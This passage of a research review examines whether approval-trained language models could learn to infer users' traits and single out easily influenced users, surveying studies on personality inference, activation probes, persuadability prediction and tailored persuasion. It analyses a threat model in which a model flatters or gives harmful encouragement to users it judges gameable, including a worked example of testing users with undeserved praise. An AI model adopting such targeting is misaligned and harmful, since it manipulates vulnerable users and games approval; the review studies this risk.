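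Zaman and Garimella also had the model explain each guess in two or three sentences. They read 600 of these explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that people who ask about technical subjects are men, that technically skilled people live in the West, that people who write fluent English are American, and that people with up-to-date interests are young. For instance, the model placed users over 45 who discussed 3D-modelling software in a younger age bracket. The model's mistakes fit its explanations well, although a model's explanation isn't always a reliable guide to what produced its answer.

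If an assistant adapted its answers to guesses like these, it would often misjudge the user. A woman who asks about Linux, for example, would get answers meant for a man, which is unfair to her. Such mistakes might seem to make targeting less of a worry, because a model that can't tell whether a user is a woman or a man seems unlikely to spot which users reward flattery.

A model's mistaken beliefs about its users are only limited reassurance, though. If people who ask about Linux tend to dislike flattery, approval training can teach a model to answer Linux questions plainly, even if the model is wrong about who asks them. Such errors affect training only when they lower the ratings, but they matter more to people who write like gameable users without being gameable.

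### Personality

Personality is closer to susceptibility than age or country is, but it isn't the same thing. Psychologists usually describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (often reversed and called emotional stability). They measure these traits with questionnaires, and researchers can check a model's estimates against the scores. Researchers usually report the match as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly.

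In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They gave the chatbot one of three instructions: to assess the user's personality without letting them notice, to get to know the user as if meeting them for the first time, or only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Afterwards the participants filled in a 60-item questionnaire, and GPT-4 estimated their personality traits from the transcript.

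The average correlation was 0.443 when the chatbot was secretly assessing people, 0.218 when it was getting to know them and 0.117 when it was an ordinary assistant. In the last setting, the correlation for at least one trait was practically zero. The chatbot's questions mattered much more than the instructions participants were given. There was no significant difference between participants told to have a natural conversation and those told to use the chatbot however they liked.

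*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.29 between the personality scores GPT models inferred from Facebook posts and the users' self-reported scores. People post about their lives on Facebook, but someone who asks a model for help with a spreadsheet may reveal little about themselves.

The participants also rated the secret assessment as no less natural or pleasant than the friendly conversation, and rated both higher than the ordinary assistant. So a chatbot can apparently get people to reveal their character without putting them off.

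Asking questions designed to reveal personality may help further. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each of five traits. To assess extraversion, for example, it asked whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. But with only 33 participants, a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.69.

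A much larger study, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), had less encouraging results. It used 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences, and compared the models' inferences with questionnaire answers collected in the same session. It tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model, and concluded that their ability to infer personality from natural speech had clear limits. The questionnaire had only ten items, which makes it less precise than the 60-item version and would lower any correlation. Still, the experiences people described in these interviews ought to reveal personality.

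Unlike these studies, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, used people's everyday chats with an assistant. They collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small text classifier called RoBERTa to place each person at one of three levels on each trait. It beat chance in several cases. They highlight extraversion, for which accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was a one-in-three guess, the classifier was right about 48% of the time.

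Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Euronews) that the study's best accuracy was 61%. The classifier did poorly on conscientiousness and better with longer chat histories. The 61% is the highest result across several traits and many topics, so it overstates typical accuracy. But RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and a larger model trained on the same examples might find more.

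Cögendez and colleagues' study is closer to approval training than the others are, because they trained their classifier. The other researchers had general-purpose models judge personality without showing them examples of how extraverts or introverts write. A company with ratings from millions of users has an enormous number of examples of how people write and what they reward.

### What a correlation means for one person

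A correlation of 0.44 means that the estimates account for about 20% of the variation between people (0.44 squared), not that they are right 44% of the time. The table below converts the three results of Peters and colleagues into the chance of being right about an individual. These illustrative calculations assume that both the true scores and the estimates follow a bell curve.

| What the chatbot was doing | Average *r* | Variation accounted for | Puts a person in the correct half | Flagged as top 2% and really there |
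|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly assessing personality | 0.443 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Getting to know the user | 0.218 | 5% | 57% | 6% |
| Acting as an ordinary assistant | 0.117 | 1% | 54% | 4% |

The fourth column shows how often the estimates correctly place a user above or below average on a trait such as agreeableness. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the ordinary assistant's estimates do only slightly better.

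The last column is more relevant to targeting. A generous assumption is that gameable users are simply the 2% of people who score highest on some trait. If a model flagged the 2% of users with the highest estimates, only about 4 in 100 flagged users would be gameable using the ordinary assistant's estimates, and 14 in 100 using those of the chatbot that set out to assess personality. Even if that chatbot flagged only the top one in a thousand, it would be right about a quarter of the time. In the invented example of the smokers, harmful encouragement was worthwhile only if the chance that a user was gameable exceeded about 55%.

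So a general impression of someone's personality, formed over 15 messages, is much too vague to make serious harm worthwhile for a model seeking approval, and would hardly make mild flattery worthwhile either. If 4% of flagged users are gameable, flattery raises total approval only if the approval lost with each ordinary user is less than about 1/24 of the approval gained with each gameable one.

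But a model doesn't have to infer someone's personality to tell that they are easy to influence. The simulated shopper who wanted to hear that stealing a phone was fine would have revealed this in his message whatever his personality. Hints like this may be much stronger evidence than anything a questionnaire measures, but studies of the Big Five can't show how often real users give them. Results could also differ with longer histories, since 15 messages are very few compared with a year of daily use.

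### Do models form a picture of the user without being asked?

In all of these studies, researchers either asked a model to guess something about a person or trained a classifier to do it. To find out whether a model also infers a user's age when the user only asks about, for example, a lease, researchers look at the model's internal workings.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula for reading something from them. If the activations at some point are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the probe calculates

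score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

and predicts, for example, "over 40" if the score is above zero. To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, researchers run the model on many conversations whose users' ages they know, record the activations, and choose the weights that best separate the groups. Then they test the probe on new conversations. The formula is deliberately simple, because a complicated one might work out the user's age by itself, and then its success would say little about the model.

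In the best-known work of this kind on users, Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2's chat version, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. They wanted to build a dashboard where people could see and control a chatbot's assumptions about them.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether these probes had detected anything beyond what was plain from the words. He trained a basic classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation text and had no access to the model's internals. It scored 92% to 98%, so the probes had no clear advantage. The conversations were role-plays that language models had written to reveal the attribute, which made the task easy for any method. Garg concludes that the results can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' attributes.

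His comparison can also support a probe's results. In one of the other studies he examined, it showed that probes used something other than wording to predict whether statements were true. He trained his word-counting classifier on statements comparing numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, where it did no better than chance. The probes got 97% right on the same test.

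Probes also did very well in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), reaching 100% accuracy by the middle layers of every model. Users introduced themselves, with or without naming their demographic group, and the conversation then ran for up to six more rounds. But before reading the activations, the researchers added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". That comes close to asking the model for a guess, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model infers without being prompted to guess.

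Scores drop sharply on real people's conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a recent large model, to guess the user's gender and age from each conversation in PRISM, a collection of chats between language models and volunteers from many countries. The model's F1 for gender was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for always guessing the most common group. For age it was 0.51, slightly worse than that baseline's 0.53. Linear probes on the activations of smaller models beat such baselines, but only in some of the later layers. Garg's objection applies here too, because beating a fixed guess doesn't show that the activations hold more information than the words do.

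The difference between this result and the 0.76 for gender in Zaman and Garimella's study probably has a lot to do with how much text the models had. Zaman and Garimella gave their model months of messages, while the PRISM test used single conversations. An assistant without memory of earlier chats is closer to the PRISM case.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a probe extracts a user's age from a model's activations, and finds more than the user's words reveal, the model might not use that information when it answers. The probe shows only that a formula can extract the age. Similarly, someone could work out a shop's opening hours from its electricity bill, even if the electricity company never had.

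To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to remove or alter the part of the activations that a probe reads, leave the rest alone, and check whether the answer changes. If the model still gives the same advice after they change its estimate of the user's age from 25 to 70, the estimate did not affect the advice.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) starts with a model's answer and traces which parts of the model produced it. In one test, a user shares a fact, such as going to the gym regularly to lift heavy weights, and asks the model to write the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The box has entries for gender, country, occupation and religion, so the model has to guess. The researchers call this dataset relatively contrived. It shows how a model arrives at a guess when the task requires one, which a request for advice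 about a lease does not.

The clearest evidence so far that models use information about users involves things users say outright, such as the money troubles that customers mentioned in the study by Jiang and colleagues. It is harder to measure whether a model gives different advice based on an age or character it has only inferred, because users who write differently often ask for different things.

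It may not matter much, though, whether a model uses such information before approval training, because the training can teach it to use information that it could already extract but ignored. In Williams and colleagues' favourite-colour experiment, nothing suggests that the model treated people who liked red differently before training.

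## Can a model predict who will be easy to influence?

Language models can predict somewhat better than chance whether a particular argument will change a particular person's mind. Most of that ability comes from reading the argument and the view it argues against, and knowing the person's history helps only a little. It's also unclear whether some people are easy to influence on any topic, which would have to be true for a model to learn to recognise them.

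Almost all of the research is about how easily people are persuaded. Few studies look at who rewards flattery, though that is what training on user approval would teach a model to notice.

### Is there a stable trait to find?

A formula from economics shows what such a trait could look like. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built simulated listeners from several formulas for how people revise their beliefs. For a claim that is either true or false, one of these, Grether's model, comes down to

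odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a perfect reasoner, α and β are both 1. Someone reads too much into evidence if their β is above 1 and too little if it is below 1.

Suppose three people each think a claim is 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) and hear evidence with a strength of 4. If α is 1 for all of them, the person with a β of 0.5 ends up at 33%, the one with a β of 1 at 50%, and the one with a β of 1.5 at 67%. Someone whose β was high in every conversation would be consistently persuadable.

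But people with the same β can change their beliefs by very different amounts. The same evidence takes a perfect reasoner who starts at 50% to 80%, and one who starts at 98% to 99.5%. A large change of mind doesn't show that someone is easy to influence, because the size of the change also depends on where they started and how good the argument was.

Part of the case for a stable trait comes from marketing research. Around 2010, Maurits Kaptein and his colleagues developed persuasion profiles, which record how strongly a person responds to different appeals, such as an expert's recommendation or a warning that stock is running out. In *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (2012), Kaptein and Dean Eckles argued that people's responses to an appeal vary widely compared with its average effect. However, someone who trusts experts but ignores warnings about stock isn't easy to influence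 in general. A persuasion profile mainly helps a seller tailor appeals to each customer, and is less useful for deciding which customers to target.

Questionnaires try to measure susceptibility directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer. Participants then filled in a questionnaire. Those who scored high on need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. But just before the questionnaire, some participants had learned how often the adviser had misled them, which may have affected how they described themselves.

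The same experiments show that how easily a person is influenced depends heavily on the circumstances, so someone who looks gullible in one setting may not in another. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't.

The main case against treating persuadability as a stable trait comes from political science. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues from a large set of survey experiments that political information moves different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in the same direction and by similar small amounts, even when they start far apart. If Coppock is right, a persuader who knows a user's party or age can predict little about how far an argument will move that user.

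Similar averages can still hide differences within each group. Half of each party might change their views a lot and the other half not at all. So Coppock's finding doesn't rule out persuadable individuals, but it suggests that the demographic facts models infer best are a poor way to find them.

### Who moves most in conversations with AI?

Users' trust in an assistant may predict how easily it can influence them. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in which those who trusted an assistant more were more persuaded by it and relied on it more. The task was a fictional scenario about which participants had no earlier opinions or knowledge. Yazan analysed trust partly as a possible effect of the assistant's style, so a model may not be able to know a person's level of trust beforehand.

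People who rated their knowledge of AI highly relied on the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more. This makes it harder to guess who is at risk, since one might expect people who know about AI to be more careful.

Other evidence suggests that the content of the model's replies matters a great deal. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a GPT model that argued against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, the researchers changed the conversations one feature at a time. The model still reduced belief when participants knew its goal was to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

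People probably change their minds most when the model has good evidence against their particular reasons. It would be odd to call someone gullible for giving up a conspiracy theory after hearing such evidence. A model trained to find people who change their minds might therefore find many who respond well to evidence and who wouldn't necessarily reward a harmful answer.

Of the strategies Jones and colleagues looked at in their transcripts, flattery had the strongest association with success. This doesn't prove that the flattery worked, because an adviser has more opportunities to praise someone who is already starting to agree.

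### Two groups who moved differently

Most persuasion studies measure people's opinions only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured opinions after every message, which let them see when people changed their minds. In one part of the study, 84 people each discussed the proposition "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued against whichever side they had started on.

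The researchers divided these people into two groups. In one, 44 people hardly moved, shifting towards GPT-5's side by an average of 3.9 points out of 100. In the other, 40 people moved by an average of 43.7 points. They shifted sharply at first and then drifted part of the way back.

The two groups are weak evidence that some people are easy to persuade and others are not, because the method would have found two groups in almost any data. The researchers used k-means, which sorts data into as many groups as they specify. It assigns each person to the nearest group average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nobody changes group.

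Suppose everyone's movement followed a single bell curve, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Cutting that curve in half would give a lower group averaging 0.03 and an upper group averaging 0.43, almost exactly what the study found. (The researchers grouped people by their whole path through the conversation and not only by where they ended, but they say that overall movement largely drove the split.)

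The groups also depend on what people did in the conversation, so nobody could have assigned a person to either group beforehand. Each person had only one conversation, so the study can't show whether the same 40 people would have moved as far on another topic.

The researchers did know beforehand how strongly people agreed with the proposition. People whose starting rating was one standard deviation higher had about 2.8 times the odds of being in the high-moving group. But 54 of the 84 people started at 65 or above, so GPT-5 was trying to lower most people's ratings, and someone who starts at 90 has more room to drop than someone who starts at 55. People who give extreme ratings also tend to give milder ones the second time, whatever happens in between. The link between starting rating and movement may therefore have little to do with anyone's character.

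People in the high-moving group had also received more emotional appeals. But GPT-5 chose its messages as the conversation went on, so it may have made more emotional appeals to people who were already responding. In a separate group of 32 people who discussed various propositions, emotional appeals were not clearly linked to how much people moved. Moore and colleagues call their findings on people's behaviour provisional.

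In a small test of prediction, the researchers also gave three simulated participants the starting beliefs of real people and compared their final beliefs with those of the real people. The average error across beliefs about the proposition and related claims was between 0.143 and 0.145. Using another real participant with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. The simulators thus predicted about as well as a comparison with a similar person, and the researchers consider the differences too small to show which simulator is best.

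One of the simulators was an ordinary language model playing the participant, much as in the training experiments on targeting. In one conversation, the simulated participant's belief rose from 3% to 92% when the persuader repeated a single sentence, but hardly moved when GPT-5 gave real arguments. A model trained on simulated users could learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

### Predicting from a user's history

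To test whether a model can predict if a message will persuade someone, researchers need a record of which messages changed people's minds. Reddit's ChangeMyView forum provides one. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 1,676 of these posts, all by people with at least 15 earlier Reddit posts or comments.

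Their system works in three steps:

1. It chooses records. A language model reads the new post and writes a query about the author, such as whether they put individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare. A search program then finds the older posts and comments that best match the query.
2. It writes a profile. A second model summarises those records in a few bullet points, for example that the author is sceptical of absolute advice.
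3. It makes a prediction. A third model reads the profile, the post and a comment, and answers "yes" or "no" as if it were the author deciding whether the comment had changed their mind.

The system had to learn by trial and error which facts about a person matter. The researchers generated many profiles, checked which ones led to better predictions, and trained the second model to write more like those. They trained the first model similarly, by rewarding queries that found useful records. Approval training could discover useful facts about users the same way, with ratings in place of deltas.

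| Model making the prediction | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

F1 again combines precision and recall, this time for "yes" answers. AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks comments. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comment that changed its author's mind than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

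With Llama-3.3-70B, the profile raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 but AUC only from 0.65 to 0.68. The model ranked about 65 of every 100 pairs correctly without any information about the author's past, and about 68 with the profile.

The two measures can diverge because F1 depends on how many comments the model labels "yes", while AUC depends only on the ranking. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 comments, of which 70 changed someone's mind. If it labels the top 300 "yes" and 42 of those are right, its F1 is 0.23. If it labels only the top 100 "yes" and 24 are right, its F1 rises to 0.28, but its AUC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed. Some of the gain with Llama-3.3-70B may come from a similar change in how many comments it labels "yes". With GPT-4o mini, the profile improved the yes-or-no answers but made the ranking slightly worse.

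Ranking matters more for the concern about approval training, because a model would learn from the rewards how readily to act. An AUC of 0.68 would be too low to help it much. If a score separated gameable users from everyone else this well, and both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary users would catch about 8% of gameable ones. A score above the cut-off would then be only four times as common among gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, and the gain from acting on a gameable user equals the loss from acting on anyone else, it would have to be 49 times as common for the model to break even.

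When Park and colleagues used GPT-5 for the final step, it scored well above GPT-4o mini from the post and the comment alone. Adding a profile barely helped, raising F1 from 0.372 to 0.379. They had trained the earlier steps to suit GPT-4o mini, and expect a larger gain if they retrained them for GPT-5. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

### Predicting a comment's success or a person's persuadability?

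The researchers kept only posts where at least one comment had earned a delta and at least one hadn't. Every poster in the data had therefore changed their mind at least once, on a forum where people go to have their views challenged. The model mostly had to predict which comments would work, rather than which people are easy to influence.

The profiles that worked best also varied with the subject. Park and colleagues sorted each profile's contents into values, emotions, ways of thinking, personality, and interests or knowledge. No category helped with every kind of post. Among posts that were neither political nor about social and moral questions, more detail about personality was correlated with better predictions when the author was interpreting something (0.52) but with worse predictions when the author was judging something (−0.32). These figures come from one model, and the pattern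 differed for other models.

This is roughly what we would expect if persuadability depends on the topic. A person's respect for tradition may matter in an argument about marriage but not in one about computer games. Profiles limited to demographic facts did poorly. With Llama-3.3-70B, their F1 was 0.38, compared with 0.47 for the trained profiles, even though both used the same retrieved records.

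The most useful records also differed from model to model. When the researchers listed the five most useful records for each post, two models shared only about 1.25 of them on average, and their full rankings had almost nothing in common. If a person's history contained clear signs of general persuadability, the models should have agreed more. But some of the disagreement may be noise, because the researchers could judge a record only by how accurate the system's predictions were when its profile drew on that record and several others.

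Simply giving a model more history didn't help either. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 0.37 with an author's latest ten records but 0.26 with the latest 500, which is worse than with no history. A company can't assume that storing more about people will make its model good at predicting them.

### Recognising persuasion as it happens

A model might predict someone's response better once the conversation has started. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on a small Llama model's activations as it processed a conversation, to detect whether the persuader had succeeded, what personality the listener had, and what kind of appeal the persuader was using. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, with about 100 examples of each kind.

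They then tested the probes on two other sets of conversations, one in which people tried to talk each other into giving to charity and one in which language models wrote both sides. The probe for success did best around the middle of the human conversations, at turns 8, 10 and 12 of about 20. In the synthetic ones, it did poorly until the last turn or two, when it became almost perfect.

The researchers say this is because the listener gives an answer at these points. Human listeners usually said about halfway through whether they would donate, then discussed practical details and said goodbye. The simulated listeners stayed sceptical until the end and then agreed. So the probe mostly recognised a decision the listener had already stated. It did much worse in the early turns, when a forecast would have been useful.

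The difference also matters for research with simulated users, because a model that practises on listeners who always decide at the end may misread real people. Even the probe sometimes mistook politeness for agreement. In one conversation, its estimate of success rose again when a listener who had refused to donate said "Have a nice day!"

No method was best at predicting every personality trait. Very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism, as estimated by the probes, flagged many listeners who weren't persuaded, with few false alarms. But high agreeableness and low neuroticism didn't pick out the listeners who were persuaded. If the same held for gameable users, a model could use personality to avoid flattering people who would react badly, but not to find people who would reward flattery.

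Even this finding may not be about character. Jaipersaud and colleagues say the flags worked best in roughly the same part of the conversation where the probe for success did well, so the flags may have detected an irritable refusal. Because the datasets contained few failed attempts, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 write more of them. Some of the disagreeable listeners may therefore be GPT-4.1's portrayals of people who refuse.

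### From changed minds to approval

All these tasks involve predicting whether someone's beliefs or actions will change. Approval training requires only predicting how they will rate an answer, which can be much easier. A model trained on ChangeMyView would mark the man who wants an apology from his sister as hard to influence, even though his rating is easy to predict.

One of the tests by Park and colleagues comes closer to predicting approval. They had Llama-3.1-8B predict which replies each person had rated highest in PRISM, a collection of volunteers' chats with language models. Giving the model a profile of the person raised F1 from 0.575 to 0.588, so the person's history again added little. But people usually prefer a clear and correct reply whoever they are, and the researchers didn't separate out cases where one person would reward flattery and another would object to it. They also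 didn't train the predicting model, whereas approval training would adjust it on every rating.

Unlike a model that must predict from old posts, an assistant can also try an answer and read the reply. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that 90% of them respond warmly to a little undeserved praise, compared with 10% of everyone else. One warm reply raises the chance that the user is gameable from 2% to about 16%. A second raises it to about 62%, if each reply counts as separate evidence. That is above the 55% needed for harmful encouragement to become advantageous in the smokers example.

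A model's ordinary answers already vary in how indulgent they are, so they can serve as such a test without any planning. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a second turn was enough to make hard-to-distinguish users easy to tell apart.

The evidence from real people is less clear. Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on comments from the middle of an exchange. The model scored an F1 of 0.27 when given the earlier turns and 0.38 when given a profile of the author. The person's history was therefore more useful than the earlier turns for predicting a change of view, at least with a model that hadn't been trained to use those turns.

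The estimate from warm replies also depends heavily on how ordinary users react to praise. If half of them replied warmly, instead of 10%, two warm replies would raise the chance that a user is gameable to only about 6%. The true share may well be closer to half, since many people enjoy compliments.

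## Does knowing who the user is make a model more persuasive?

A model that can't predict who will be swayed might still use what it knows about a person to choose better arguments. It could argue for a tobacco tax by describing hospital wards to a retired nurse, or by telling a student how much smoking costs. Researchers have tested this kind of tailoring by giving a model personal facts about some participants but not others. In the largest trial, tailoring made the model less than half a point more persuasive on a 100-point scale. The best-known trial seemed to show a much bigger gain, but its most important comparison is no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected it in September 2026.

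### GPT-4 in a debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for short written debates. Everyone first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Chance then decided which of four opponents they faced:

1. a person who knew nothing about them
2. a person who could see the six facts
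3. GPT-4 without the facts
4. GPT-4 with the facts

There were 150 debates of each kind, spread evenly over 30 propositions, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants were also randomly assigned a side to argue, whatever they believed. They had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. When it had facts about its opponent, it was instructed to use them to make its arguments more convincing to that person.

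Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed some of the scores so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They then estimated how much each kind of opponent changed the odds of a higher final score, accounting for the starting score.

Compared with a human opponent who had no facts about the person they were debating, GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds that the person ended up on their opponent's side by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 81% of people changed their minds. If 30% of people end up on their opponent's side after debating a human, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. The ends of the interval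 correspond to 35% and 53%.

The researchers also report that when the two opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the facts was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. This restates the 1.812 figure, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) is 0.644.

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | What 30% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with facts, against a person without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 44% |
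| GPT-4 without facts, against a person without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 34% |
| A person with facts, against a person without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4 with facts, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 39% |

Only the last row measures what GPT-4 gained from knowing about its opponent. The first row compares a model that has this information with a person who doesn't, so both the debater and the information differ.

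The original article gave a P value of 0.04 for the comparison in the last row and concluded that GPT-4 did much better with the facts than without them. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that they had miscalculated this value and that it should be 0.07. If the facts made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison can't establish on its own that the facts helped. The interval runs from slightly lower odds to more than double the odds.

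GPT-4 beat people convincingly with the facts and not without them, but this doesn't show that the facts made the difference, because one result can pass the 5% threshold and another miss it when the gap between them is due to chance. The 81% figure comes from the comparison with human debaters, but *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes the trial as finding that language models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics.

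The shift in opinion is also modest. In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 with facts about them ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent than people who debated a person, which is 9% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. In an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people who debated a person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with facts about them moved 0.14 points closer. More than half of the difference therefore came from people moving away from a human opponent. The researchers suspected that participants partly persuaded themselves of their assigned side, because they wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

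### The largest trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. Most then spent an average of seven turns and nine minutes talking with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

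The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to put the participant's starting score and explanation into the model's instructions. They also trained models to imitate persuasive conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine other facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Finally, they trained a reward model to predict which reply would change the person's opinion most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, with or without the personal information.

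On average across all of these, personal information made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. Since the interval excludes zero, tailoring probably helped. But conversations shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average, so personal information accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect.

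| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a reward model choose the replies of openly available models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
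| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The third method is the closest to approval training, because the reward model learned from the outcomes of 56,283 conversations without anyone specifying which facts mattered. If facts such as age and party were very useful for persuading people, the reward model should have learned some of their value. But it could only select from replies that a model had already written, so it couldn't find an approach that none of those replies used.

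Telling the models to adapt to their audience didn't work well either. One prompt told the model to connect the issue to the listener's core moral values, and another told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than a prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Two other experiments on politics found no clear gain. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages to persuade people, using their own answers about their demographics and politics. According to Salvi and colleagues, the messages were broadly persuasive, but tailoring them did not make them significantly more so. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a cruder technique on 4,955 people by having GPT-4 imitate the language and beliefs of an American political party.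 These messages were about as persuasive as GPT-4's ordinary ones.

In trials reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), conversations with an AI advocate changed people's preferences between political candidates. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports that the effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. The trials measured the effect of the whole conversation, so they don't show whether personal information made the model more persuasive.

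### Matching messages to personality

The best evidence that tailoring works comes from studies that matched messages to personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to suit the recipient's psychological profile. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. In a 2024 experiment by Simchon and colleagues, which Salvi and colleagues also describe, ChatGPT reworded political advertisements to suit people's Big Five traits. The reworded advertisements were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

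Matz and colleagues compared personalised and generic messages from the same model, and repeatedly found that the personalised ones were more persuasive. Because this comparison directly addresses the question, it deserves more weight than the first row of the debate trial's results. But the sub-studies averaged only about 255 people each, and experiments of that size tend to overstate the effects they find. The sub-studies are good evidence that personalisation can work, but weaker evidence of how much it adds.

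An assistant would also have to work out the user's personality for itself. We can estimate what this costs. Suppose a model chooses between a message for extraverts and one for introverts, and the benefit of the right choice is proportional to how far the person is from average. If true scores and estimates both follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, then

benefit using estimates = *r* × benefit using true scores.

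Given the correlations Peters and colleagues found, a chatbot that tried to assess people's personality would keep about 44% of the benefit, and an ordinary assistant would keep about 12%.

Timm and colleagues combined personality with invented statistics. Each of their 33 participants had four debates with GPT-4o mini and read two short written arguments, for a total of 198 trials. In one kind of debate, the model simply tried to persuade them. In another, it could make up statistics and sources. In a third, it received the person's age, gender, profession, education and main country of residence, along with their scores on a ten-item personality test.

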